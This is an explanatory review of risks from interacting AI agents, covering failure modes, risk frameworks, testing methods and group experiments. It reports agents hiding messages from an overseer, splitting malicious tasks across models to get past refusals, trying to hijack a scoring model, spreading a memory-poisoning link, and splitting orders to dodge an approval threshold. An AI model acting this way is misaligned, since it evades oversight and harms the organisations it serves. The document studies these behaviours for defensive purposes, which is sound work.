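# Risks of interaction between AI agents: frameworks, testing, assurance and accountability

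## What agent-to-agent interaction is and why it needs its own risk assessment

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Businesses use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and individuals use them to run errands online. When two or more agents can affect each other's actions or knowledge, they form a multi-agent system. Such a system can fail even if every agent passed its own tests. If the agents belong to different organisations, perhaps nobody can see the whole failure or stop it. Research on these risks covers how these failures happen, how to find them before they do damage, and who is accountable for them.

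### Agents and the links between them

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, take an agent apart into three pieces. The model does the planning: it takes in text and puts out text. A layer of software around it, the harness, turns that text into actions, such as running a command or sending a request to a website, and turns the outcome back into input for the model. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. More software, the scaffold, adds whatever the job needs, for instance particular tools or a memory. The loop is what makes the whole thing an agent. A program that pushes documents through a model in a fixed order has no loop, and can't try another route when the first one fails. (Words like "plan" describe the model's output, which would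 count as planning if a person had written it. They make no claim about a mind.)

A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. Some links are direct, such as a message in plain English or a structured call from one program to another. Agents can also affect each other indirectly, through something that one changes and the other reads, such as a file, a calendar or a price. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' plain-language companion to the Gradient Institute's report, gives the example of two sellers' agents that watch each other's prices. One raises its price by a dollar, the other does the same instead of undercutting it, and the price keeps climbing, even though the agents exchanged no messages and neither principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) asked for this.

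The shared environment is whatever connects the agents, such as a message channel, a file store, a registry or a market. One design can run as many instances at once, each with its own working context. Each instance counts as an agent, so there can be far more agents than designs.

### From risk factor to consequence

Reid and colleagues use an invented case to show how the parts of a risk fit together. A contractor asks a company chatbot to book a flight to Sydney next week for a conference, and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a plain-English sentence that leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps by assuming the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. That assumption is usually right, but this time the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

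The free-form handoff is a risk factor, which is a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. Many plain-English requests are handled correctly. The failure mode is the specific way the system fails, here a communication failure between two agents, and the consequence is the money spent on a useless ticket. Controls act at different stages. A form with a compulsory field for the departure airport is a prevention control, because the booking agent stops and asks if the field is empty. A cancellation window is a recovery control, because it limits the damage once the failure is under way. Both are of little use without foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, which let someone work out afterwards which agent passed what to whom.

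Assurance is evidence, which others can examine, that the system and its controls work as claimed. For the booking form, this evidence could come from deliberately submitting incomplete requests and checking whether the form blocks them. Real deployments are more complicated than this example because one risk factor can contribute to several failure modes, and one control can guard against several.

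ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, splits risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) applies these three phases to AI agents. In identification, people list what could happen; the paper lists six failure modes for systems inside one organisation. In analysis, they measure what they can about likelihood and impact. In evaluation, they decide whether the risk is acceptable or needs treatment. AI researchers also use "evaluation" to mean a technical test of a model, which causes confusion.

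A test might show that the booking agents buy the wrong ticket 3% of the time, but not whether that rate is tolerable. That depends on what a mistake costs and what the controls cost. A firm might accept a 3% error rate for taxi bookings but not for insurance payouts. In both reports, Reid and colleagues leave that judgement to the organisation that deploys and governs the agent.

### Why tests of single agents do not add up

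Suppose five agents work in a chain, each taking the previous one's output as its input, and each gets its own step right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, and no later agent corrects an earlier one, the final result is right only when all five steps are right:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

If five agents work in a chain and each shows a 2% error rate when tested separately, the chain as a whole would get nearly 10% of its results wrong. A chain of ten such agents would get about 18% wrong.

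The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If the system caught and fixed half of all errors, each step would in effect be right 99% of the time and the chain about 95%. But the evidence on correction isn't encouraging. Reid and colleagues, in the 2026 report, cite an experiment by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents repaired only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

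Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can raise or lower the system's reliability. If all five agents fail on exactly the same 2% of cases, the chain is right 98% of the time, which is more often than if their errors were independent. If the five agents vote instead, the majority is wrong in about one case in 13,000 when errors are independent, but in one case in 50 when they are identical, and the wrong vote is then unanimous. Real models fall between these extremes. Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Testing agents individually can't measure this rate, because it describes pairs.

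The calculation also ignores how serious each error is. In a hypothetical example from the 2025 report, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a bar chart as showing 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent then places rush orders for materials, the planning agent books overtime and pulls workers off other products, and the logistics agent hires a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. The calculation counts this as one error in one step, even though the cost grew as each agent acted on the forecast.

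All of these failures start with somebody's mistake, but interaction can also cause a failure when nobody has made one. In another of the 2025 report's examples, a retailer's forecasting agent correctly spots a craze for retro games consoles and predicts a 300% jump in demand. The stock agent places a very large order based on the current price. The pricing agent, using the same forecast, raises the price by 250%, and customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. A test of the pricing agent alone would have shown it raising prices when demand rises, as it is meant to. The fault lies in the combination of the two agents' decisions, so only a test with both agents running could reveal it.

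That example is made up, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a real one from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents then treated the file as proof that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted. The whole group dropped its work to "recover" the list, although humans repeatedly told the agents that there had never been one. A single-agent test might well have caught the original fabrication, since language models are known to make things up, but it could not have shown that other agents would treat an empty file as evidence for it.

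The channels that let agents help each other are often the ones that spread problems between them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents in use, describes two agents that solved a problem downloading PDF files by sharing what they knew about their systems. In another case, an outsider planted in one agent's memory a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that outsiders could edit. That agent shared the link with a second agent unprompted, which gave the attacker a way into both. Blocking communication between the agents would have kept the attack from spreading, but it would also have prevented the agents in the first case from solving their download problem together.

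### Whether interaction is a risk of its own

Not everyone thinks interaction between agents should be treated as a separate risk. One of the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in themselves. This view has some merit. Reid and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 report that many of the failures they examine spread or amplify the failures of single agents, and the department acknowledges in its summary that none of them is entirely new. Many of the controls companies have long used to coordinate unreliable people also apply to agents, such as limiting what each employee may do, keeping audit trails, and making sure that whoever requests a payment can't also approve it.

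Some of the ways organisations control risk from employees don't work for AI agents. Dismissal and personal liability don't deter software. A mistake can pass through a chain of agents before a human supervisor has read the first message, and a flaw in one design repeats in every instance of it, whereas employees tend to make different mistakes.

A separate assessment is also needed for a more practical reason, even if the catalyst view is right. A deploying organisation can test, fix or switch off its own agent, but it may have no access to the agent it interacts with or to the medium between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that failures that compound across deployments require system-level measures, which no single party can put in place alone. An assessment that covers only one agent will miss these failures, whether or not they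 are of a new kind.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, is the broadest official statement on the subject and treats interacting agents mainly as a reliability problem. Agents may miscoordinate, come into conflict, or collude when nobody wants them to. Errors can pass between them, for example when a lead agent splits a literature review among several subagents, and agents that share a base model or the same tools may fail together. When the review appeared in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence for such failures in deployed systems to be limited, though they thought the risks might grow as these systems spread. They were also unsure whether computer scientists' earlier research on multi-agent systems, which began long before language models, applies to current agents. For policymakers,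 they add that liability is hard to assign if nobody can tell when and how a failure occurred.

### How common interacting agents are

Agent-to-agent interaction was not very common in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and narrowed the answers down to 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of those whose builders named the main users, 92.5% served people and the rest served other software. About 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. The sample leaned towards the researchers' professional networks, and they don't present their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence.

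In mid-2026, companies with several agents still rarely connected them by design, according to people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups who spoke to Reid and colleagues for their 2026 report. Coding tools were an exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Employees' assistants also occasionally interacted through shared documents and calendars. Customer-facing agents had narrow duties, and when one handed over to another, usually only one was active at a time and the receiving agent got the full context. That leaves few opportunities for the failures described above. However, Reid and colleagues spoke to only a small group, and the market is changing quickly.

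Newer surveys suggest that the use of agents is growing. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) covers 204 leaders of US organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, 18% of the organisations were orchestrating several agents across workflows, up from 9%. For the third quarter, KPMG reported that 25% were developing or implementing multi-agent systems, compared with 6% in the previous two quarters. The 18% and the 6% cover the same quarter, so the two surveys must have measured different things and should not be read as a single trend. "Developing" can also mean a pilot with two agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up agents of any kind, compared with 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations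 stayed at 22%. The growth among large companies seems real, but it is still unknown how many of them run agents that depend on each other for anything important.

None of these surveys counts interactions with counterparty agents, which are agents run by another party. Reid and colleagues heard that these interactions had begun, as consumers' broad, goal-driven agents, such as OpenClaw, were starting to turn up as "users" of services that companies had designed for people. Consumers can use such agents without clearance from a risk department. The company providing the service may have a single, tightly limited chatbot, which it tested thoroughly with human customers. It may well have placed that chatbot in the simplest of the Australian framework's three governance tiers, where one organisation governs every agent, but that condition no longer holds once a customer sends their own agent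 to deal with the chatbot.

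## Two reports of 2025: a catalogue of interaction risks and a testing method for one organisation

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published a catalogue of what can go wrong when advanced agents interact. In July the Gradient Institute published a method for testing agents that all belong to one organisation. The catalogue is much broader and includes many risks that no single organisation could test for.

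### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but still get in each other's way. Agents with different goals are in conflict when the result could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. This broad definition covers both wars and the unintended overfishing of a lake. Agents collude when they cooperate where people wanted competition, as when sellers' pricing software keeps prices high. The catalogue leaves out any risk that a single AI system could pose in essentially the same way.

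To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old. One learned from US examples to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned from Indian examples to pull over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each model followed the rule it had learned. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often agents in real use will have incompatible habits.

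Conflict, too, can arise without a malfunction. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many people had such an assistant, restaurants would be fully booked but have empty tables, even though every assistant had done what its user wanted. They therefore argue that aligning each agent with its own principal's values and preferences isn't enough for safety when agents have different principals.

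For collusion, they cite work by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model had to hide a message in harmless-looking text and a second had to recover it, while an equally capable overseer read their exchange. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the test didn't show whether they would do so unprompted. Still, the more capable models did better without any training in concealment.

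Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, because these arise from the agents' goals, which more capable agents may be better at achieving.

### Seven risk factors

The catalogue also lists seven risk factors, which can contribute to more than one kind of failure. One is information asymmetry, as when a used-car seller knows more about the car than the buyer does. Software can exploit it too. In one experiment, a trading agent trained to maximise its profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the state of the market.

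Network effects appear when agents pass things on to each other. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite the articles in different styles. GPT-3.5 answered about 96% of the questions correctly from the text at the start, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. An editor who compared each version only with the previous one could easily miss the average loss of about 6% per rewrite.

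Selection pressures determine which behaviour survives, in training or in the market. Vallinder and Hughes had populations of agents play a repeated game in which later generations could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation rates stayed at 80–90% among agents built on Anthropic's Claude, started at around 70% and declined among those built on GPT-4, and often fell below 60% among those built on Google's Gemini.

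Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops between agents that react to each other. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs had contributed to the crash but had not caused it.

Commitment and trust can do harm as well as good. Agents that can't make binding promises may miss deals that would help both sides, but the ability to make binding commitments also makes threats believable. Ransomware works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the files after payment.

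Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, separate programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together design a dangerous compound. Hammond and colleagues call this part of the catalogue speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case in which emergent agency among agents built on language models posed an obvious risk.

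The last factor, multi-agent security, covers attacks that need several agents. Jones and colleagues split malicious tasks between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model with fewer safeguards. When the task was to write vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the two together succeeded 43% of the time.

The evidence for these seven factors is uneven. The flash crash involved no language models, and the experiments used models that their developers have since replaced several times. The result from Jones and colleagues is probably the most durable, because the attack needs only two models with different strengths and different safeguards, and such pairs are still easy to find. Hammond and colleagues admit that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. The list is more useful for reminding someone which risks to look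 for than for counting them.

### What the catalogue proposes

Hammond and colleagues complained that developers tested their models in isolation, although the models would soon have to deal with each other. They want tests with many different partners, including malicious ones, and tests of whether a group can do something dangerous that its members can't do alone. They also suggest planting "honeypots", situations in which an agent could cheat another agent and has reason to believe that nobody is watching. Above all, they want studies that compare the results of such tests with what happens in real deployments, since without those nobody knows whether a good score predicts good behaviour in use. Rival developers would have to cooperate on much of this, and commercial secrecy makes that harder. Governments could help arrange the cooperation, for instance through their AI safety institutes.

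The governance proposals start with documentation. A model card, the standard description of a model, covers one system that no longer changes. An "ecosystem graph" would instead record which products depend on which models and datasets, so that a regulator could see how many services would fail together. Hammond and colleagues also want identifiers for agents, ways to undo what agents have done, and automatic pauses like those that halt trading when prices move too fast. They expect companies to build communication protocols without being asked, because protocols make agents more useful and therefore more profitable. They argue that incident reporting needs public support because companies don't earn anything from it. They also see two gaps in liability, since it may be unclear who is responsible for one agent and how to divide responsibility among several.

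Most of this is an agenda for researchers and governments. An insurer that wants to connect its claims agent to its payments agent next month can use little of it.

### Six ways for a company's own agents to fail

Reid and colleagues wrote their 2025 report for that insurer. They assume that one organisation decides how to configure and deploy every agent, and they focus more on agents that fail through incompetence than on agents that deceive. The agents may answer to a central orchestrator, work on a shared problem as a loose swarm, or serve separate departments and interact as needed. Exposure to most of the six failure modes rises as control becomes less centralised.

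Cascading reliability failures start with the uneven abilities of language models. A model may solve expert programming problems but fail at a simple web page, or change its answer when a question is rephrased. People find this hard to anticipate because they expect someone who is good at physics to be good at mathematics too. Errors can then spread when agents interact, because an agent will typically accept and build on a strange figure that a human colleague might question, as the purchasing agent did with the misread bar chart.

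In a communication failure, information is accurate when one agent sends it but wrong by the time another acts on it. Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in which a grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. A public relations agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power as normal. They all switch on their appliances, and the substation fails again.

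The best-known evidence on such failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, Cemri and colleagues studied seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Human annotators read the records and sorted the failures into 14 modes. About 42% of the failures came from the specification and design of the system, about 37% from misalignment between agents, and the rest from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time.

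The 37% includes failures that better communication would not prevent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same scheme, and its definitions for this group cover agents that withhold information, ignore another agent's input or fail to ask for clarification. They also cover agents whose actions contradict their own stated reasoning, which can happen without any other agent involved. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a system fails.

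Reid and colleagues suggest a more capable model as a remedy or, failing that, more precise instructions about when to ask and what to pass on. Cemri and colleagues, however, found that changing prompts and protocols was not enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better base models would not fix every kind of failure either, because a badly organised group of capable individuals can still fail. The data from Cemri and colleagues come from models of the GPT-4o generation, so the exact shares have probably shifted. But *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, found that ignored input and incorrect verification were still the dominant errors in its failed runs.

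### Three agents and a vote

The third failure mode, monoculture collapse, undermines the usual remedy for unreliable agents, which is to use several and compare their answers. In an example from Reid and colleagues, five agents, all variants of one base model, check transactions for fraud. Fraudsters find wording that this model misreads, so all five agents approve the fraudulent transactions. The system reports high confidence because the agents agree.

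A smaller case shows what is at stake. Suppose three agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two agents are wrong or if all three are. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

So voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If all three agents are wrong on exactly the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the other two agents add nothing. If the agents are always right or wrong together on half of the questions and err independently on the other half, the rate is halfway between, at 6.4%. If errors always came in pairs, with a different pair of agents each time, the majority could be wrong on 15% of questions, which is worse than using a single agent.

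The effect on confidence is larger than the effect on accuracy. A unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 times when errors are independent, but when errors coincide, every answer is unanimous and one in ten is wrong. Treating agreement as proof is therefore much riskier when errors coincide, and a manager can't tell from the votes alone whether they do.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how far real models are from independence. Using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, they calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The 60% figure comes from a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, so models picking among these at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate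 was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Buying a second model from a different supplier may therefore help less than a company hopes, and less still as models improve.

These figures can't be applied directly to the voting example. Two agents that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer, so the example depends on how often they are wrong on the same question, which the 60% doesn't measure. Some of the agreement could also come from faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, the good models will all be marked wrong for the same answer, which might explain part of the link with accuracy.

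*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on voting. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote scored lower than the best model partly because weaker models outvoted it. Even so, using the vote as a safety measure would have made the system less accurate than using the best model alone.

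The company should measure joint errors on its own cases. Reid and colleagues suggest giving all five fraud agents the same transactions, including kinds of fraud that are new to them, and checking whether they miss the same frauds. They warn against relying on how similar the agents' answers look, since two agents can make the same mistake in different words.

### Conformity, poor guesses and rival targets

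Conformity bias leads to the same false consensus as a monoculture, but it develops as the agents talk, whereas a monoculture exists before they start. Language models tend to agree with whoever they are dealing with, even at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. If one agent makes a confident claim and a second agrees, a third that disagrees has to contradict both. In the example from Reid and colleagues, a panel of agents is planning a product launch. An early speaker recommends social media, and no agent goes on to consider trade shows, which would have suited the market better. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of debates between agents in which the pressure to agree could suppress a correct minority view.

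A tester can separate the two problems by asking each agent for its answer in private and then letting them confer. If the private answers share the same mistake, more discussion won't help, and the company needs different models or an outside source of facts. If agents give up good answers during the discussion, the company could hide their votes from each other, change the speaking order or appoint a devil's advocate.

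Deficient theory of mind is an agent's failure to work out what other agents know, want or will do next. It caused the problem with the retro games consoles, where the stock agent didn't consider that the pricing agent would react to the same forecast. Reid and colleagues propose a test in which every agent writes down, before each step, what it expects the others to do, and the tester compares these predictions with what the agents do. Recorded failures are a poorer guide, because a failed run seldom has a single clear cause. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark, started from Cemri and colleagues' public collection of 1,642 annotated runs and ended up with 39 clean test items about a partner agent's state.

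The sixth failure mode, mixed motives, can occur because agents with the same owner may still have different goals. For example, a retailer tells one agent to keep products in stock and another to avoid tying up cash in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months' supply, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything "critical", so the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. The stock agent responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

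The six failure modes don't form a tidy classification. The console case could count as poor communication or poor theory of mind, and Reid and colleagues treat monoculture as a failure mode, while Hammond and colleagues treat it as an instance of a risk factor, network effects. Improvements in models may also affect the six differently. Better models should misread fewer charts and ask more sensible questions. But if Kim and colleagues are right, better models share more of their mistakes, and Reid and colleagues expect mixed motives to get worse as agents become more sophisticated at pursuing their own objectives. In mid-2025 they judged that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that weren't capable enough. A company using the report now should give more weight to mixed motives than Reid and colleagues did.

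### Testing in stages

The method begins by checking whether a test result justifies the conclusion that someone wants to draw from it. Reid and colleagues call this validity and borrow five kinds of it from research on measurement. The stock and cash agents illustrate each kind.

A test has content validity if it covers the situations that matter, such as a supplier going bankrupt as well as an ordinary month. It has criterion validity if its scores match a trusted outcome, for example if simulated shortages predict real ones. It has construct validity if it measures what the company cares about. Here the test lacks construct validity if the company looks only at the two agents' own targets, since both agents meet them while profits fall. A test has external validity if behaviour in it carries over to the real warehouse. Consequential validity concerns what would happen if the company trusted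 a wrong result.

Before launch, the testers rely mainly on simulation. They build an artificial environment of customers, suppliers and a bank balance, and put the real agents into it with the same prompts, tools and controls that they will have in use. They then simulate several months of trading, because the agents respond to earlier events and no single prompt would reveal the $9,999 orders. The testers must also repeat each run many times, since a language model can act differently in identical conditions, and they should vary the wording of the prompts to see whether small changes affect the result.

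Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and reality. If the agents fail in 1% of simulated months and the factor is three, the company should plan for 3%. They recommend a larger factor for a more complicated setting but give no way to calculate it, so testers must use their judgement. The factor also makes no allowance for failures that never occurred in testing, because three times zero is zero. A tester who sees no failures in 300 independent runs can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate in the simulation is below about 1%, and should apply the safety factor to that figure.

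The results need baselines. One is how well a human team does the job, and another is how the same system did at launch, which helps to reveal later decline. A third is how well a single agent does the whole task, which can call the use of several agents into question. Cemri and colleagues found that multi-agent systems often performed very little better than one agent, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites later work in which single agents with the same tools and information often did as well or better for much less money. When that happens, using a single agent is the cheapest way to control the risks of interaction, because it removes the interaction.

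Observational data are records of agents' messages, actions, memories and stated reasons, in simulation or in use. The stated reasons need care because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. The records contain too much text for people to read, so testers use another language model as a judge. Reid and colleagues insist that testers check the judge against human readers and repeat the check whenever the system changes.

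*Ask Your Advisor* reports that Cemri and colleagues' automated annotator agreed with experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, a judge can agree with people about the failures it flags and still overlook others. For *MASIF* (2026), two people reviewed 45 records that a judge model had already marked and found 21 more failures. Only five of the 21 were found independently by both people, so human readers aren't a perfect standard either.

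The judge can also have the same blind spots as the agents. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrate weaker models, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they would have given it themselves. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. An agent may also try to influence the judge. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on made-up documents about tricks for manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. It tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another model, but never with a human scorer.

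In red teaming, testers deliberately disrupt the system. They give the agents contradictory goals, withhold information from one of them, break a tool or add a faulty agent. This is the better way to look for rare failures, which ordinary simulations may never produce. For the manufacturer with the misread bar chart, Reid and colleagues would insert the wrong figure and add up the cost of everything the other agents then ordered. They would also time how long a human manager took to trace the problem back to that figure. Because developers have a deadline to meet, the testers should be independent of them, or at least have incentives to find real faults.

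All this happens in four stages, each with more at stake. The first uses simple simulations, and the second uses a sandbox, which is a realistic copy of the workplace with no connection to the real one. The third is a pilot with real but limited work and extra human supervision, and the fourth is full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before it, the company stops and finds out why. Reid and colleagues point out that the extra supervisors in the pilot may quietly fix coordination problems, which then appear once the company withdraws those supervisors.

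### What the method leaves out

Reid and colleagues offer no data showing that companies that follow these steps have fewer failures, and their worked cases are invented. They acknowledge that the field is young and that companies rarely publicise their failures. The method sensibly combines techniques from elsewhere, but it has not yet been shown to predict problems among agents.

It also covers how likely a failure is but not how severe, and ranking risks by frequency alone can put the wrong ones first. A mistake that affects 5% of orders and costs $20 each time costs an average of $1 per order. One that affects 0.01% of orders and costs $1 million each time costs an average of $100 per order, but it would probably never occur in a short simulation.

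The omission is also only partial. Under the method, testers examine the most critical abilities first and aim red teaming at the most damaging failures, so they have to judge severity before they start. The report includes a short set of questions for this, about how far and how fast harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and what else it might set off, but the company has to answer them.

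The assumption that one organisation controls every agent is the bigger restriction. A faithful simulation needs every agent's model, instructions and tools, and a supplier or competitor has good reasons not to share these. The assumption can fail even inside one company. Reid and colleagues say that any agent needs retesting after a software update, but a company that rents its model may not control when the model changes. Its agents may also read web pages and emails written by outsiders.

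The evidence on failures has similar limits. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure modes with failures that developers had recorded on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Of the recorded failures, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart among the 14, although the 14 make finer distinctions about coordination between agents. Cemri and colleagues studied systems in which the agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that have separate principals and keep information private, and found some failures that can't occur in a shared system.

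Others change meaning, because the same act can serve one principal and fail another. Cemri and colleagues' list of failures includes "information withholding", but an agent that withholds its principal's highest acceptable price in a negotiation is doing its job. Before scoring such an act, a tester must decide whose interests count. A company that tests only its own agents can decide this by itself.

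## Experiments that test groups of agents

The Gradient Institute's testing method did not include data on how often groups of agents fail. In 2026 several research teams began collecting such data by giving a group of agents a job and counting how often the group broke a rule. Most of these experiments are artificial, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often real systems fail. The experiments are more useful for showing which faults a company can find only by running its agents together.

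### A rule that no single agent breaks

Suppose a shop has three service agents, for support, billing and retention. Each can give a customer a credit of up to $100 without approval, but the shop caps the total at $200 per customer per quarter. A customer complains to all three and gets $100 from support, $70 from billing and $80 from retention. Each agent has stayed within its own limit, but the total of $250 exceeds the shop's cap.

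The fault appears only when all three agents deal with the same customer. Testing them one at a time or in pairs would not reveal it, because two agents can pay at most $200 between them.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a set of tests for failures of this kind inside organisations. They start from what the organisation needs to keep true. Each risk in their scheme pairs an operation with a property that the operation must preserve. In the shop, the operation is granting credits and the property is:

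support + billing + retention ≤ $200

The three individual limits allow a total of $300, so they can't guarantee it.

A broken rule counts as an interaction failure only if the tester can show that agents or their records met at some point, that this point contributed to the failure, and that the property failed where it matters. The tester must prove all three from specific steps in the record. If the support agent alone had paid $250, the shop would have lost the same money, but through one agent's error. Passing something on isn't in itself a contribution. If one agent invents a figure and the next repeats it with its source and caveats intact, only the first has failed. If the second records the figure as verified, the handoff has made the error worse and counts as a contribution.

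Ma and colleagues record separately whether the workflow finished its task and whether a later step caught the problem. This distinction matters in the shop because all three complaints end with a satisfied customer, so the completion rate alone would look perfect.

The 13 risks fall into five groups. Repeated small actions can together exceed a limit, two agents can approve each other's requests without proper checks, or one team can take too much of a shared resource. In reviews, agents may defer to rank or drop an expert's objection from the record. Handoffs can change what information means, lose part of it, or make one source look like several. Delegation can leak data, leave no one responsible for a check, or let one role make decisions that belong to another. When agents bid for work, confident ones can beat competent ones, and agents may start to overstate their abilities.

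### Five small workplaces

Ma and colleagues turned one risk from each group into a simulated workplace with its own roles, policies, documents and tools, and ran each simulation with ten models. Because they had planted the facts, software could check many outcomes directly. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged outcomes that depended on the meaning of a text.

| What the agents do | What counts as a failure | How often it happened |
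|---|---|---|
| Five service agents handle one customer's complaints | Credits pass a $40 cap, though each is within a $20 limit | 47 of 60 runs (78%) |
| A reviewer investigates an outage that a powerful vice-president blames on a supplier | The official report wrongly blames the supplier | 24 of 120 runs (20%) |
| Six agents handle a request for a discount | The email to the customer misstates whether anyone approved the discount or submitted it for approval | 38 of 150 runs (25%) |
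| An assistant asks a specialist agent about a confidential record | Restricted information reaches an employee who may not see it | 70 of 90 runs (78%) |
| A coordinator picks an agent to review a contract | It passes over the only reviewer with access to the necessary policies | 149 of 240 runs (62%) |

In one run of the credit test, the first three payments had used up the $40 limit. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and the next agent read the new total of $50 and paid $15. Showing agents the running total is therefore not enough, and a control also has to block payments over the limit.

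The workflow made overspending tempting. The cap was in a handbook that agents had to search for, and no software enforced it. Looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes, and the target for handling a whole complaint was six to ten. Larger payments raised the satisfaction score that some agents used to judge their success. GPT-5.6 Sol played a customer who wanted money from everyone and didn't mention earlier credits. The 78% therefore comes from a badly designed workflow with an opportunistic customer, but agents still exceeded the cap in 70% of runs under the milder of two levels of performance pressure.

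In the outage test, the official report repeated a false claim blaming the supplier in 20% of runs when the vice-president made it, but in only 1.7% when an intern did. The vice-president's cases also closed fastest, because reviewers opened fewer records. A manager who tracked only closing times would have rated these cases best, despite the errors. In a smaller follow-up of 48 runs, power over the reviewer seemed to matter more than job title, but the difference could be due to chance.

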